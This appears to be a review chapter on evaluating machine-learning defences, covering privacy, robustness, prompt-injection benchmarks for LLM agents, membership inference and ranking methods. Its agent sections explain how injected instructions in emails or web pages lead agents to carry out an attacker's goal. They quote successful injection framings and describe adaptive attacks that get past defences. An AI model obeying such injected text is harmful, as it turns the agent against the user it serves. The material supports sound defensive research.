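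### A proven limit for distributed training

Experiments cannot show that a conflict is unavoidable, but a theorem can. Allouah and colleagues proved one in 2023, in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They consider n machines, such as servers in different hospitals, that train a model together without sharing their records. Each machine has k records and must keep them differentially private even from the other participants. Up to b of the machines may be faulty or hostile and send arbitrary messages. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error of any method that meets both requirements is, in the worst case, at least

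d/(ε²nk²) + (b/n) · 1/(ε²k²) + (b/n) · G²

where d is the number of parameters and G measures how much the data differ between honest machines.

The term d/(ε²nk²) is the error added by privacy, and it remains even if every machine is honest. The term with G² is the error added by tolerating hostile machines. It remains even without privacy, because a hostile machine can pass for an honest one with unusual data. The middle term appears only when the system needs both protections, because the noise that honest machines add to hide their records makes it harder to tell which messages are false. More records per machine reduce this term, while a smaller ε or a larger share of hostile machines increases it.

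"Robustness" in this theorem means tolerating corrupted machines during training. The attacker does not alter the images that the finished model classifies, so the result does not settle whether a privately trained network must be easier to fool with adversarial examples.

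## Defences for language models and their cost to ordinary use

Evaluators can count an image classifier's mistakes because it picks from a fixed list of classes. They need other measures of accuracy, robustness and privacy for a language model, which writes text and can also act when software connects it to an email or bank account.

Evaluations of language models replace clean accuracy with task success, the share of ordinary tasks that the model completes, and the rate of wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal happens when the model or a filter around it turns down a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Attack success, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, replaces robust accuracy, so lower is better. Privacy is measured by membership inference or by extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to reproduce passages of its training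 text.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated applications for testing agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the banking simulation, a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. An attacker who wants the agent to send money to another account hides an instruction to do so in text that the agent will read while it works. This attack, called a prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the outside text in the same form and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

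AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four groups: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in its group gives

40 · 6 + 21 · 5 + 20 · 7 + 16 · 9 = 629 attack cases

Each agent gets three scores:

- **Task success without attack** is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injection, without harmful side effects.
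- **Attack success** is the share of the 629 cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards. A second language model could evaluate the results instead, but the injected text might manipulate it too.

The second score matters because an injection can stop an agent from completing the user's task even when it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal.

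### Why text attacks have no agreed radius

Researchers who test image classifiers can agree to limit the attacker to changing each pixel value by at most 8. No comparable limit exists for text. An attacker who controls an email can write anything in it, and the text need not look innocent to a person if only the agent reads it. Debenedetti and colleagues leave limits on the length or format of injected text to future work.

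For images, a larger perturbation radius always means a stronger attacker. Two collections of injected texts usually can't be ranked this way, and small changes in wording affect how often an attack succeeds. Against an agent running GPT-4o, three simple wordings, such as "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal, succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases. Presenting the goal as an important message from the user raised the success rate to about half (the paper gives both 47.7% and 57.7%). A version that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but one that wrongly addressed GPT-4o as Claude succeeded in only 23.7%.

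Benchmark designers also disagree about where the attacker may write. AgentDojo puts some injections in the main text of a harmless person's website. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic, and their newer benchmark, *AgentDyn*, allows injections only in the page's advertising banner.

If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some attack goals may never succeed against a given agent, but a single-attempt success rate can still make a persistent attacker look much less dangerous than they are.

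### Seven agents on two benchmarks

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared five existing defences with their own:

- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool's output.
- Spotlighting marks tool outputs as data that the agent should not obey.
- An injection detector, a small trained classifier, looks for instructions in tool outputs.
- Progent blocks tool calls that break a policy, which a language model writes for each task.
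- CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text.
- Kairos, their own system, holds back actions that it cannot trace to a trusted source. The agent carries on working until a second language model approves or rejects them.

The table gives the three scores on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues measured all the AgentDyn figures except those for Kairos. The "important message" attack was used on both benchmarks.

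| Defence | AgentDojo, no attack | AgentDojo, under attack | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, no attack | AgentDyn, under attack | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 87.6% | 63.7% | 44.6% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Injection detector | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
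| Progent | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% |

For the undefended agent on AgentDojo, the rates of task success under attack and attack success add up to 106.8%. The agent must therefore have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in some cases, and these cases count as successes for the user.

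On AgentDojo, only prompt sandwiching has higher task success than Kairos without attack, and only CaMeL has lower attack success. The designers of Kairos ran the comparison themselves, testing each defence once. Kairos's lead of 2.4 points over the undefended agent on unattacked tasks is about two tasks out of 97, too few to show an improvement. Its security advantage over prompt sandwiching and spotlighting is far too large to be chance. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every action it had held back, attack success hardly changed but task success fell to 42.7%, so the second model's approvals account for half of the system's task success.

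Hempel and colleagues rank defences by a single number:

net resilient performance = task success without attack · (1 − attack success)

By this measure, the undefended agent scores 43.8% and CaMeL 37.9%. The undefended agent therefore ranks higher, even though it follows nearly half of all injected instructions and CaMeL follows almost none. That ranking may suit someone whose agent rarely reads outside text, but it would hardly suit a bank.

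Several defences perform much worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. The AgentDyn tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. The injection detector misclassifies these as attacks, and CaMeL cannot respond to them because its program is fixed. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero means little here, because an agent that does nothing would also score zero.

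Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist injections, had the best balance between security and usefulness in the AgentDyn tests. It completed 55.0% of tasks without attack and 53.4% under attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. The original Llama model completed 10.0% of tasks without attack. Training against injections seems unlikely to explain such a large gain, so something else in the set-up may have held the original model back.

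Both benchmarks probably underestimate how useful the stricter defences could be, because the tests include no person to approve a blocked action. They probably also underestimate attack success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and suspect that many newer models were trained on the "important message" template.

### One defence, several verdicts

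Another simple defence is the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model chooses which tools the task needs and disables the rest. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the filter fails when the user's task needs the tools the attacker wants, which happened in 17% of their cases.

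Four evaluations reach different results on how much the filter impairs ordinary use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside other AgentDojo defences. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes the filter's scores from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 of the tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) tests it on one group of AgentDojo tasks.

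| Evaluation | Task success, undefended | Task success, tool filter | Attack success, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Least-Privilege Auditing* | 67.1% | 69.7% | 6.5% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83.0% | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| *NOMOS* | 79.2% | 58.3% | 11.8% |
| Li and colleagues (AgentDyn) | 53.3% | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Without an attack, the filter does not reduce task success in the first row, but reduces it by 10 points in the second and 21 in the third. Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from the baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 69.0% for the undefended GPT-4o agent without an attack, not 83.0%, so the filter's 73.1% is a gain of 4 points over their baseline. The 21-point loss comes from 48 runs, apparently three of each of 16 tasks, in which the filtered agent succeeded 28 times and the undefended one 38 times. Under attack, the filter raised task success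 by 5 or 6 points in the first two evaluations but lowered it in the other two.

CaMeL's results vary even more. Without attacks, its task success on AgentDojo is 53.6% in the published figure that Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote, 38.0% in the *Kairos* comparison and 29.9% in *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's released code. Under attack, *SecureClaw* reports 31.0% task success and no successful attacks. CaMeL stops nearly every attack in all three evaluations, but it remains unclear how much it reduces task success in ordinary use.

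How well a defence works also depends on the agent's underlying model. Hempel and colleagues found that prompt sandwiching lowered attack success only from 47.0% to 44.6% with GPT-4.1, but from 28.3% to 14.4% with Qwen3.6-35B.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with this defence completed 74.1% of tasks without attack and 69.2% under attack, and no attacks succeeded. They take this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and propose an attack that rewrites its text in response to the defence.

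### What earlier tests had missed

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, examined how designers had tested their own defences. Two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain a language model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Their designers measured attack success mainly with one injected instruction, to print the word "Hacked!". They measured usefulness by how often GPT-4 preferred the defended model's answers to those of an older model, davinci003. The defended and undefended models beat davinci003 about equally often, so the designers concluded that the defences had not reduced usefulness.

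Two models can beat a weak opponent equally often without being equally good. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were built from. GPT-4 is known to have judged the original tests; in the direct comparison, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%. Jia and colleagues also scored all three models on tasks with known answers: seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and a set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives these scores and, for the language tasks, the scores of attacks whose text a program had optimised to succeed. All scores run from 0 to 1.

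| Model | Language tasks | Multiple choice | Optimised attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences made the model noticeably worse at ordinary work. StruQ gave no protection against the adapted attack, while SecAlign stopped it about half the time. The attack scores come from only 50 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are far above the 0.04 and 0 that the designers reported for optimised attacks.

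The adapted attack exploited the special markers that both defences use to separate instructions from data. The defences remove these markers from outside text, so Jia and colleagues replaced them with the ordinary words or symbols whose representations in the model are most similar to those of the markers.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Simple injections scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets of tasks. The model was therefore still vulnerable, but we can't tell how much the training helped without comparing it to a version that wasn't trained this way.

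*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises academic evaluations for using attacks that do not adapt to the defence, a known problem in research on image defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in October 2025 that most of the defences they tested were far weaker against adaptive attackers than first reported. In the *Kairos* study, an attacker who could rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Kairos and 7.7% against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked.

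### When nearly every alarm is false

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to catch prompt injections or requests for help with crimes. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests:

true alarms = 100 · 90% = 90

false alarms = 999,900 · 1% = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

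Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the filter blocks everything it flags, it refuses about 10,000 people with harmless requests and stops 90 attacks, while 10 attacks still get through. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Whether even 1% is acceptable depends on the harm an attack could do and on what happens after an alarm, since a request for confirmation inconveniences the user much less than a refusal.

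False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a filter may check every tool output. AgentDyn tasks take about seven steps on average. If the filter had a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and its errors were independent, it would interrupt nearly 7% of harmless tasks.

Some detectors flag harmless text far more often. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, flagged 89% of harmless texts in their language tasks, yet its AUC, a common summary score for detectors, was 0.92 out of 1. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. It doesn't depend on the threshold above which the detector flags a text, so a detector can rank texts well and still flag nearly all of them. Attention Tracker, another detector, had a perfect AUC on the multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of attacks.

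A fair comparison would set two filters to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many attacks each one catches, much as Aerni and colleagues compared privacy defences at similar accuracy. The harmless texts used to measure false alarms need to include difficult cases, such as outside text that contains useful instructions. If such cases are rare in the test, a filter that removes every instruction will seem to have almost no effect on ordinary use.

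A filter's effect on usefulness also depends on what it does with flagged text. With PromptGuard 2, a later version, a GPT-4o agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks without attack but only 20.8% under attack. When PromptGuard 2 finds an injection, it discards the whole tool output, including the information the user needed. *PIArena* (2026), another benchmark, does not report task success under attack for detectors, because flagged inputs receive no response. No response is a failure for a user who still needs the task done, so leaving it out of the results hides part of the filter's effect on usefulness.

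### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

The defences described so far protect a model's behaviour, whereas DP-SGD protects its training data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used DP-SGD at Google to train a language model with a billion parameters. They applied it throughout pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Using DP-SGD only in later training would have left that text unprotected.

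The guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for a sequence of 1,024 tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes). An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% confident that it was.

The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, not to a whole document or person. The team packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. By the simplest calculation, a short document that appears in seven sequences has an ε of 7 · 2 = 14, which is a very weak guarantee. Protection is weaker still for someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

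To test for extraction, the team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted both exact and near matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text by this measure, but they detected no memorised text in VaultGemma. Like any average, this result could still miss a few badly exposed records.

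The benchmark scores show how much the defences impair ordinary use. ARC-E consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, SIQA covers social situations, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary training | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
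| GPT-2 1.5B, ordinary training | 51.1% | 47.9% | not given | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The largest loss is on TriviaQA, which is plausible because a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to learn without memorising part of them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less factual when it wrote longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma's average factual accuracy score was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

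Private training probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, an older generation. A better baseline would be a model of the same size and design, trained on the same text without clipping or noise.

### Does membership inference measure membership?

Membership inference can overstate how much an ordinary language model leaks. For images, researchers can randomly choose which photographs to leave out of training, so members and non-members differ only by chance. But researchers studying a finished language model usually have to find non-members afterwards. If they choose articles published after training ended, an attack can succeed by recognising newer topics, even if the model has memorised nothing.

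*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, tested six such datasets with a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. The classifier never used the language model, yet it found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. High attack success on these datasets is therefore poor evidence of leakage.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two reasons why the attacks may perform poorly when the comparison is fair. Models are often trained on each text only once, among an enormous number of others, so a single text may leave little trace. Members and non-members can also overlap. An article outside the training data may share long passages with one in it, which makes the correct answer unclear.

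Weak attacks could be another reason. Strong attacks such as LiRA compare the target with reference models, but pre-training even one large language model is too expensive for most researchers. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) carried out such attacks and reports that they can succeed on pre-trained language models.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues, more fundamentally, that an attack cannot show a developer used a particular article unless we know how often it would wrongly flag a model that had not trained on that article. Estimating that rate requires comparable texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not, and an outsider usually cannot obtain them. The objection has less force against a developer's own audit, because the developer can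 hold back randomly chosen texts before training.

To make the comparison fairer, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary. It also includes an unmatched version of the data to measure how much differences in these features affect the results. The paper tests 15 attacks on four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and reports true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%. That is 50 times the rate that Aerni and colleagues used for images, and too high to show whether an attack can identify any text with confidence.

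## What a fair evaluation would require

Researchers who try to hide people's identities in video agree even less on how to test a defence. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 papers on software that recognises what someone in a video is doing, such as falling or cooking, without revealing who they are. No two papers used the same evaluation protocol, and only about 40% came with code. Twenty papers tested against a naive attacker, who takes no account of the defence, and three against an adaptive attacker, who does. Practice in the whole field is probably worse, since the review excluded 14 papers that described a defence but gave no measurement or proof of privacy.

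Some of the review's numbers are inconsistent. One table lists 13 papers that use cMAP, a score for how well a classifier can still guess attributes such as gender from the protected video, while another lists only six. For one well-known method, the review gives two different drops in accuracy, from 98% to 84% and from 84% to about 70%. Ul Amin and colleagues also call rankings across papers unreliable, yet place whole families of methods on a single chart of privacy against accuracy. The gap between the counts of naive and adaptive attackers is too large for a few such errors to reverse.

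The evidence on robustness papers is less systematic. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that most proposed defences were soon shown to have incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and cited 17 papers in support. Because these citations cover known failures rather than a sample of defences, we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, but often a poor one. Readers therefore need to know whether anyone tried to break a defence and how hard they tried.

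### A protocol in seven steps

The failures in earlier comparisons suggest this order of work:

1. Fix the threat model before training anything.
2. Give every defence and every baseline the same data, computing power and tuning.
3. Train each defence at several settings to trace a curve of operating points.
4. Attack each defence adaptively and state the effort spent.
5. Measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and leakage on the same trained models.
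6. Report the worst-affected records and the uncertainty of each figure.
7. Publish the models.

If researchers choose the threat model after seeing the results, they can choose one that favours their own defence. In *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) propose a template with five fields: what the attackers can do, whether they work together, who is trusted, which failures are acceptable and what the test covers. They wrote it for models that many participants train together, but the fields apply to other systems too.

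Small differences in the threat model can change the results. The owner of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. If one paper counts only those errors and another also counts harmless programs that the detector blocks, they will report different robust accuracies for identical defences. The threat model should also say what the defender may keep secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each answer qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. Specifying the threat model takes hardly any computing power, and it excludes defences built for other attackers. The organisation that will use the model is best placed to specify it, since it knows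 who might attack.

Equal training prevents evaluators from mistaking a better training recipe for a better defence, which can easily happen on RobustBench. Each method could get the same number of tuning runs, say 30, with separate validation images so that none is tuned on the test set. The undefended network and a matched DP-SGD baseline need the same tuning. A defence with six settings will be harder to tune in 30 runs than a defence with one, but its users would face the same difficulty.

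"Equal computing power" can mean equal total computation or an equal number of training steps. A step of adversarial training can take nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, so equal total computation would allow only a ninth as many steps. Evaluators should say which they held equal and report the computation used. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, observe that such comparisons of computation are rare. They point to VNN-COMP, a competition in verifying neural networks that gives entrants shared code and a prescribed computing environment, though it covers only one family of methods. The organisers of a similar competition could pay for the computing while each defence's designers tuned their own entry.

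Tracing a curve for each defence prevents the comparison of one method's most private setting with another's most accurate one, but it is also the part of the evaluation where computing needs grow fastest. If a leakage test needs 64 networks per setting, four defences at five settings each require 1,280 networks. Evaluators could reduce this to 272 by training one network per setting, choosing one setting for each defence so that clean accuracies match, and training 63 more networks at each chosen setting. They would then know the leakage at only one point on each curve, and leakage can change abruptly between settings, as it did for DP-SGD in the retest of privacy defences. Even 272 networks are more than many university groups can train, so funders or companies with spare computing capacity would have to help.

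Adaptive attacks prevent the error that has overturned the most published results, and they take the most skill. In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it too. They concede that this is difficult and slow, and that evaluations suffer as a result. Designers also have a motive to stop attacking their own defence early. A separate team could instead attack every defence in the comparison, with two people spending two weeks on each. The team would publish the attacks they tried, the computation they used and the lowest robust accuracy they had reached by the end of each day. If the lowest accuracy was still falling on the last day, the defence's true robust accuracy is probably lower than the team's final figure.

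Ul Amin and colleagues recommend a fixed reference attacker, such as a small standard network with published training settings. Using the same attacker makes results comparable, but a defence can improve its score by obstructing that attacker, as *MeanSparse* did with AutoAttack. A reference attacker is therefore useful as a minimum test alongside adaptive attacks. The main cost of adaptive attacks is salaries, which conferences or funders could pay. Alternatively, competing teams could attack one another's defences.

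Measuring everything on the same models stops researchers from taking the best accuracy from one training run and the lowest leakage from another. It also reveals interactions, such as private training making a network easier to fool. The few hundred mislabelled pictures added to the training set as canaries may lower accuracy, and training one extra network without them would show by how much. The evaluation takes little computing compared with training, and the designers can supply it, although a group that specialises in evasion attacks may need a partner who knows membership inference.

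The sixth step prevents averages from hiding the records or classes that fare worst, and chance differences from determining the ranking. For leakage, this means choosing canaries to suit each defence and reporting results for ordinary records alongside them. Average accuracy can also mislead. A classifier with 88% clean accuracy over ten equally common classes might reach 91% on nine of them and only 60% on the tenth. A robust accuracy of 52% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Retraining adds further variation, which can be measured using the 64 networks from the leakage test, so the extra time needed is mostly for attacking several of them.

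Publishing the models makes mistakes easier to correct. Published models would have spared Athalye's team most of the time it spent rebuilding defences. Publication is riskier when the data are sensitive, because a model trained on patients' scans may reveal private information about the patients. Researchers can compare methods on public data and release everything. A hospital could pay for a secure service that lets approved testers attack a model already in use.

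Few research groups could afford all seven steps. Ul Amin and colleagues suggest phasing in their protocol, starting with accuracy, one privacy measure, a stated threat model and published code. However, they explicitly require adaptive attackers only in the third and last phase. A group with little money would do better to publish its models and invite attacks than to add measurements made with a weak attack.

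### Choosing between four defences

Suppose an evaluator applies the protocol to four image classifiers and gets these invented results. Leakage is the true positive rate on canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so lower is better.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| B | 88% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 88% | 52% | 6% |
| D | 87% | 51% | 8% |

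C dominates D, because it is better on all three measures. Anyone who cares only about these measures can reject D without deciding how much each one matters. (If the evaluator attacked only 1,000 images, though, the one-point difference in robust accuracy could easily be chance.)

None of A, B and C dominates another. A makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary images, B withstands the most attacks and C leaks the least. To put them in order, one could calculate a weighted score:

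score = w₁ · clean accuracy + w₂ · robust accuracy + w₃ · (100% − leakage)

| Weights (clean, robust, leakage) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | **84.3** | 82.2 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 55.7 | **64.0** | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 70.0 | 67.7 | **78.0** | 76.7 |

Each of the three comes first under one set of weights. D is behind C in every row and would be under any other positive weights. The equal weights in the last row are not neutral either. Measuring leakage at a false positive rate of 1% would have changed the differences between the defences on that measure, and therefore its influence on the total.

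A buyer with fixed requirements doesn't need to assign weights to the metrics. If the model must have at least 88% clean accuracy and at most 10% leakage, only C qualifies. A buyer who needs at least 55% robust accuracy and can tolerate leakage would choose B.

### Why there is no neutral overall ranking

One way to avoid weights is to compare the defences in pairs and prefer whichever does better on more measures. A beats B on clean accuracy and leakage, B beats D on clean and robust accuracy, and D beats A on robust accuracy and leakage. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Removing D does not solve the problem. C then beats A and A beats B, but B and C tie because each is better on one measure and their clean accuracy is the same.

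Such circles occur in real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with measures that included accuracy, response time and answer length. It found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4.

Adding up each defence's ranks on the three measures always produces an order, but that order can depend on which other defences are included. With only A, B and C, A's ranks total 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 and B's total 2.5 + 1 + 3 = 6.5, so A is ahead. (B and C tie for second on clean accuracy, so each gets a rank of 2.5.) When D is added, the totals become 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 for A and 2.5 + 1 + 4 = 7.5 for B, so B is ahead, even though A's and B's results haven't changed and nobody should choose D. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals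 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some such defect. If there are at least three candidates and at least two voters, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking and also satisfy these conditions:

- If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
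- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking, and adding up ranks breaks the second condition. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to machine learning, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. It covers ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, but not cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores. The theorem therefore does not apply to a weighted score, but somebody has to choose the weights. Numerical scores do not guarantee stability either. In results for seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks on the project page of their research group, Social Foundations, the more a benchmark's tasks differed in which models did best, the more sensitive its ranking was to trivial changes.

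Arrow's theorem is also less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real measures may disagree in more orderly ways. Gordienko and colleagues look for cases in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in each direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested. Versions of a single defence at different strengths may often fit the pattern, as the five TRADES networks do for clean and robust accuracy. But a consistent ranking is still not neutral, because majority voting gives each measure one vote, whether it concerns the exposure of medical records or a slightly longer response time.

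In practice, nobody needs an overall ranking, because a hospital and a car manufacturer have different requirements and can each apply their own to the same published measurements. NIST takes a similar view. It asks evaluators to measure a new defence's attributes together and to compare defences on a Pareto plot. It says that in most cases "there is no mathematically best trade-off", so organisations may have to decide which attributes matter most for the system and its use. It also acknowledges that evaluating the attributes together takes more resources.

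This advice depends on choosing the right axes. The illustration in the NIST taxonomy shows only accuracy and robustness. On such a chart, B dominates C because it has the same clean accuracy and is more robust. An evaluator who relied on that chart alone would discard C, the only defence that met the first buyer's requirements.

Allouah and colleagues also argue that priorities should depend on the application, and suggest choosing two of robustness, privacy and efficiency and relaxing the third by a stated amount. For example, groups of hospitals training a shared model tend to put privacy and efficiency first. But relaxing robustness too far is dangerous. In an experiment the paper cites, an attacker could reduce a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance by poisoning the data of 10% of the hospitals. Each measure therefore needs a minimum standard, even if it is a low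 priority.

Minimum requirements are value judgements too, and they can exclude a defence that misses a cut-off by a fraction of a point. But there are good reasons to prefer them to an overall score. Patients or regulators can more easily understand and dispute a limit of 10% leakage than a weight of 0.05 in a score. Requirements can also show that no available defence is good enough, whereas a ranking always puts one first.

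### Could guarantees replace attacks?

Adaptive attacks are expensive, and a better one may always appear. It is therefore tempting to compare defences only by what their designers can prove. One method of proving robustness, randomised smoothing, works with almost any network. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common label as its answer. Let p₁ be a cautiously low estimate of how often that label occurs and p₂ a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any total change smaller than

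radius = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, then σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1% give a guaranteed radius of 0.58.

This radius limits the total change to the image, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 test limits the change to each pixel value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the same amount t, the total change is √3072 · t, or about 55t. A guarantee of 0.58 therefore covers such changes only up to about 0.0105 per value, or 2.7 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is a third of the usual limit of 8. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion and warn that users may rely on a certificate that doesn't match the attack they face. For example, such guarantees usually don't cover rotating the image.

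They also object that a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same for similar images, not that it is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive one too. This is a serious limitation for someone running a classifier without knowing the true labels. An evaluator knows them, and can calculate the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the full radius. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance that the estimates of p₁ and p₂ are wrong.

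Certificates and attacks are most informative together. If 40% of test images are correctly classified and certified, and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A second defence that an attack has reduced to 35% is certainly less robust. If the second defence instead has no certificates and 55% accuracy under attack, either defence could be the more robust. A ranking by certificates alone would give zero to this second defence and to most adversarially trained networks.

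Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. This is a good reason to state a certificate's limits clearly, but not to leave the certificate out of a comparison.

The case for guarantees is stronger for privacy. Cyffers stresses that a differentially private model stays private whatever anyone later computes from it, while a measurement based on current attacks may not hold against future ones. She would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims privacy without differential privacy. That burden now often falls on other researchers, who may need a new attack for every flawed method and get little credit for it.

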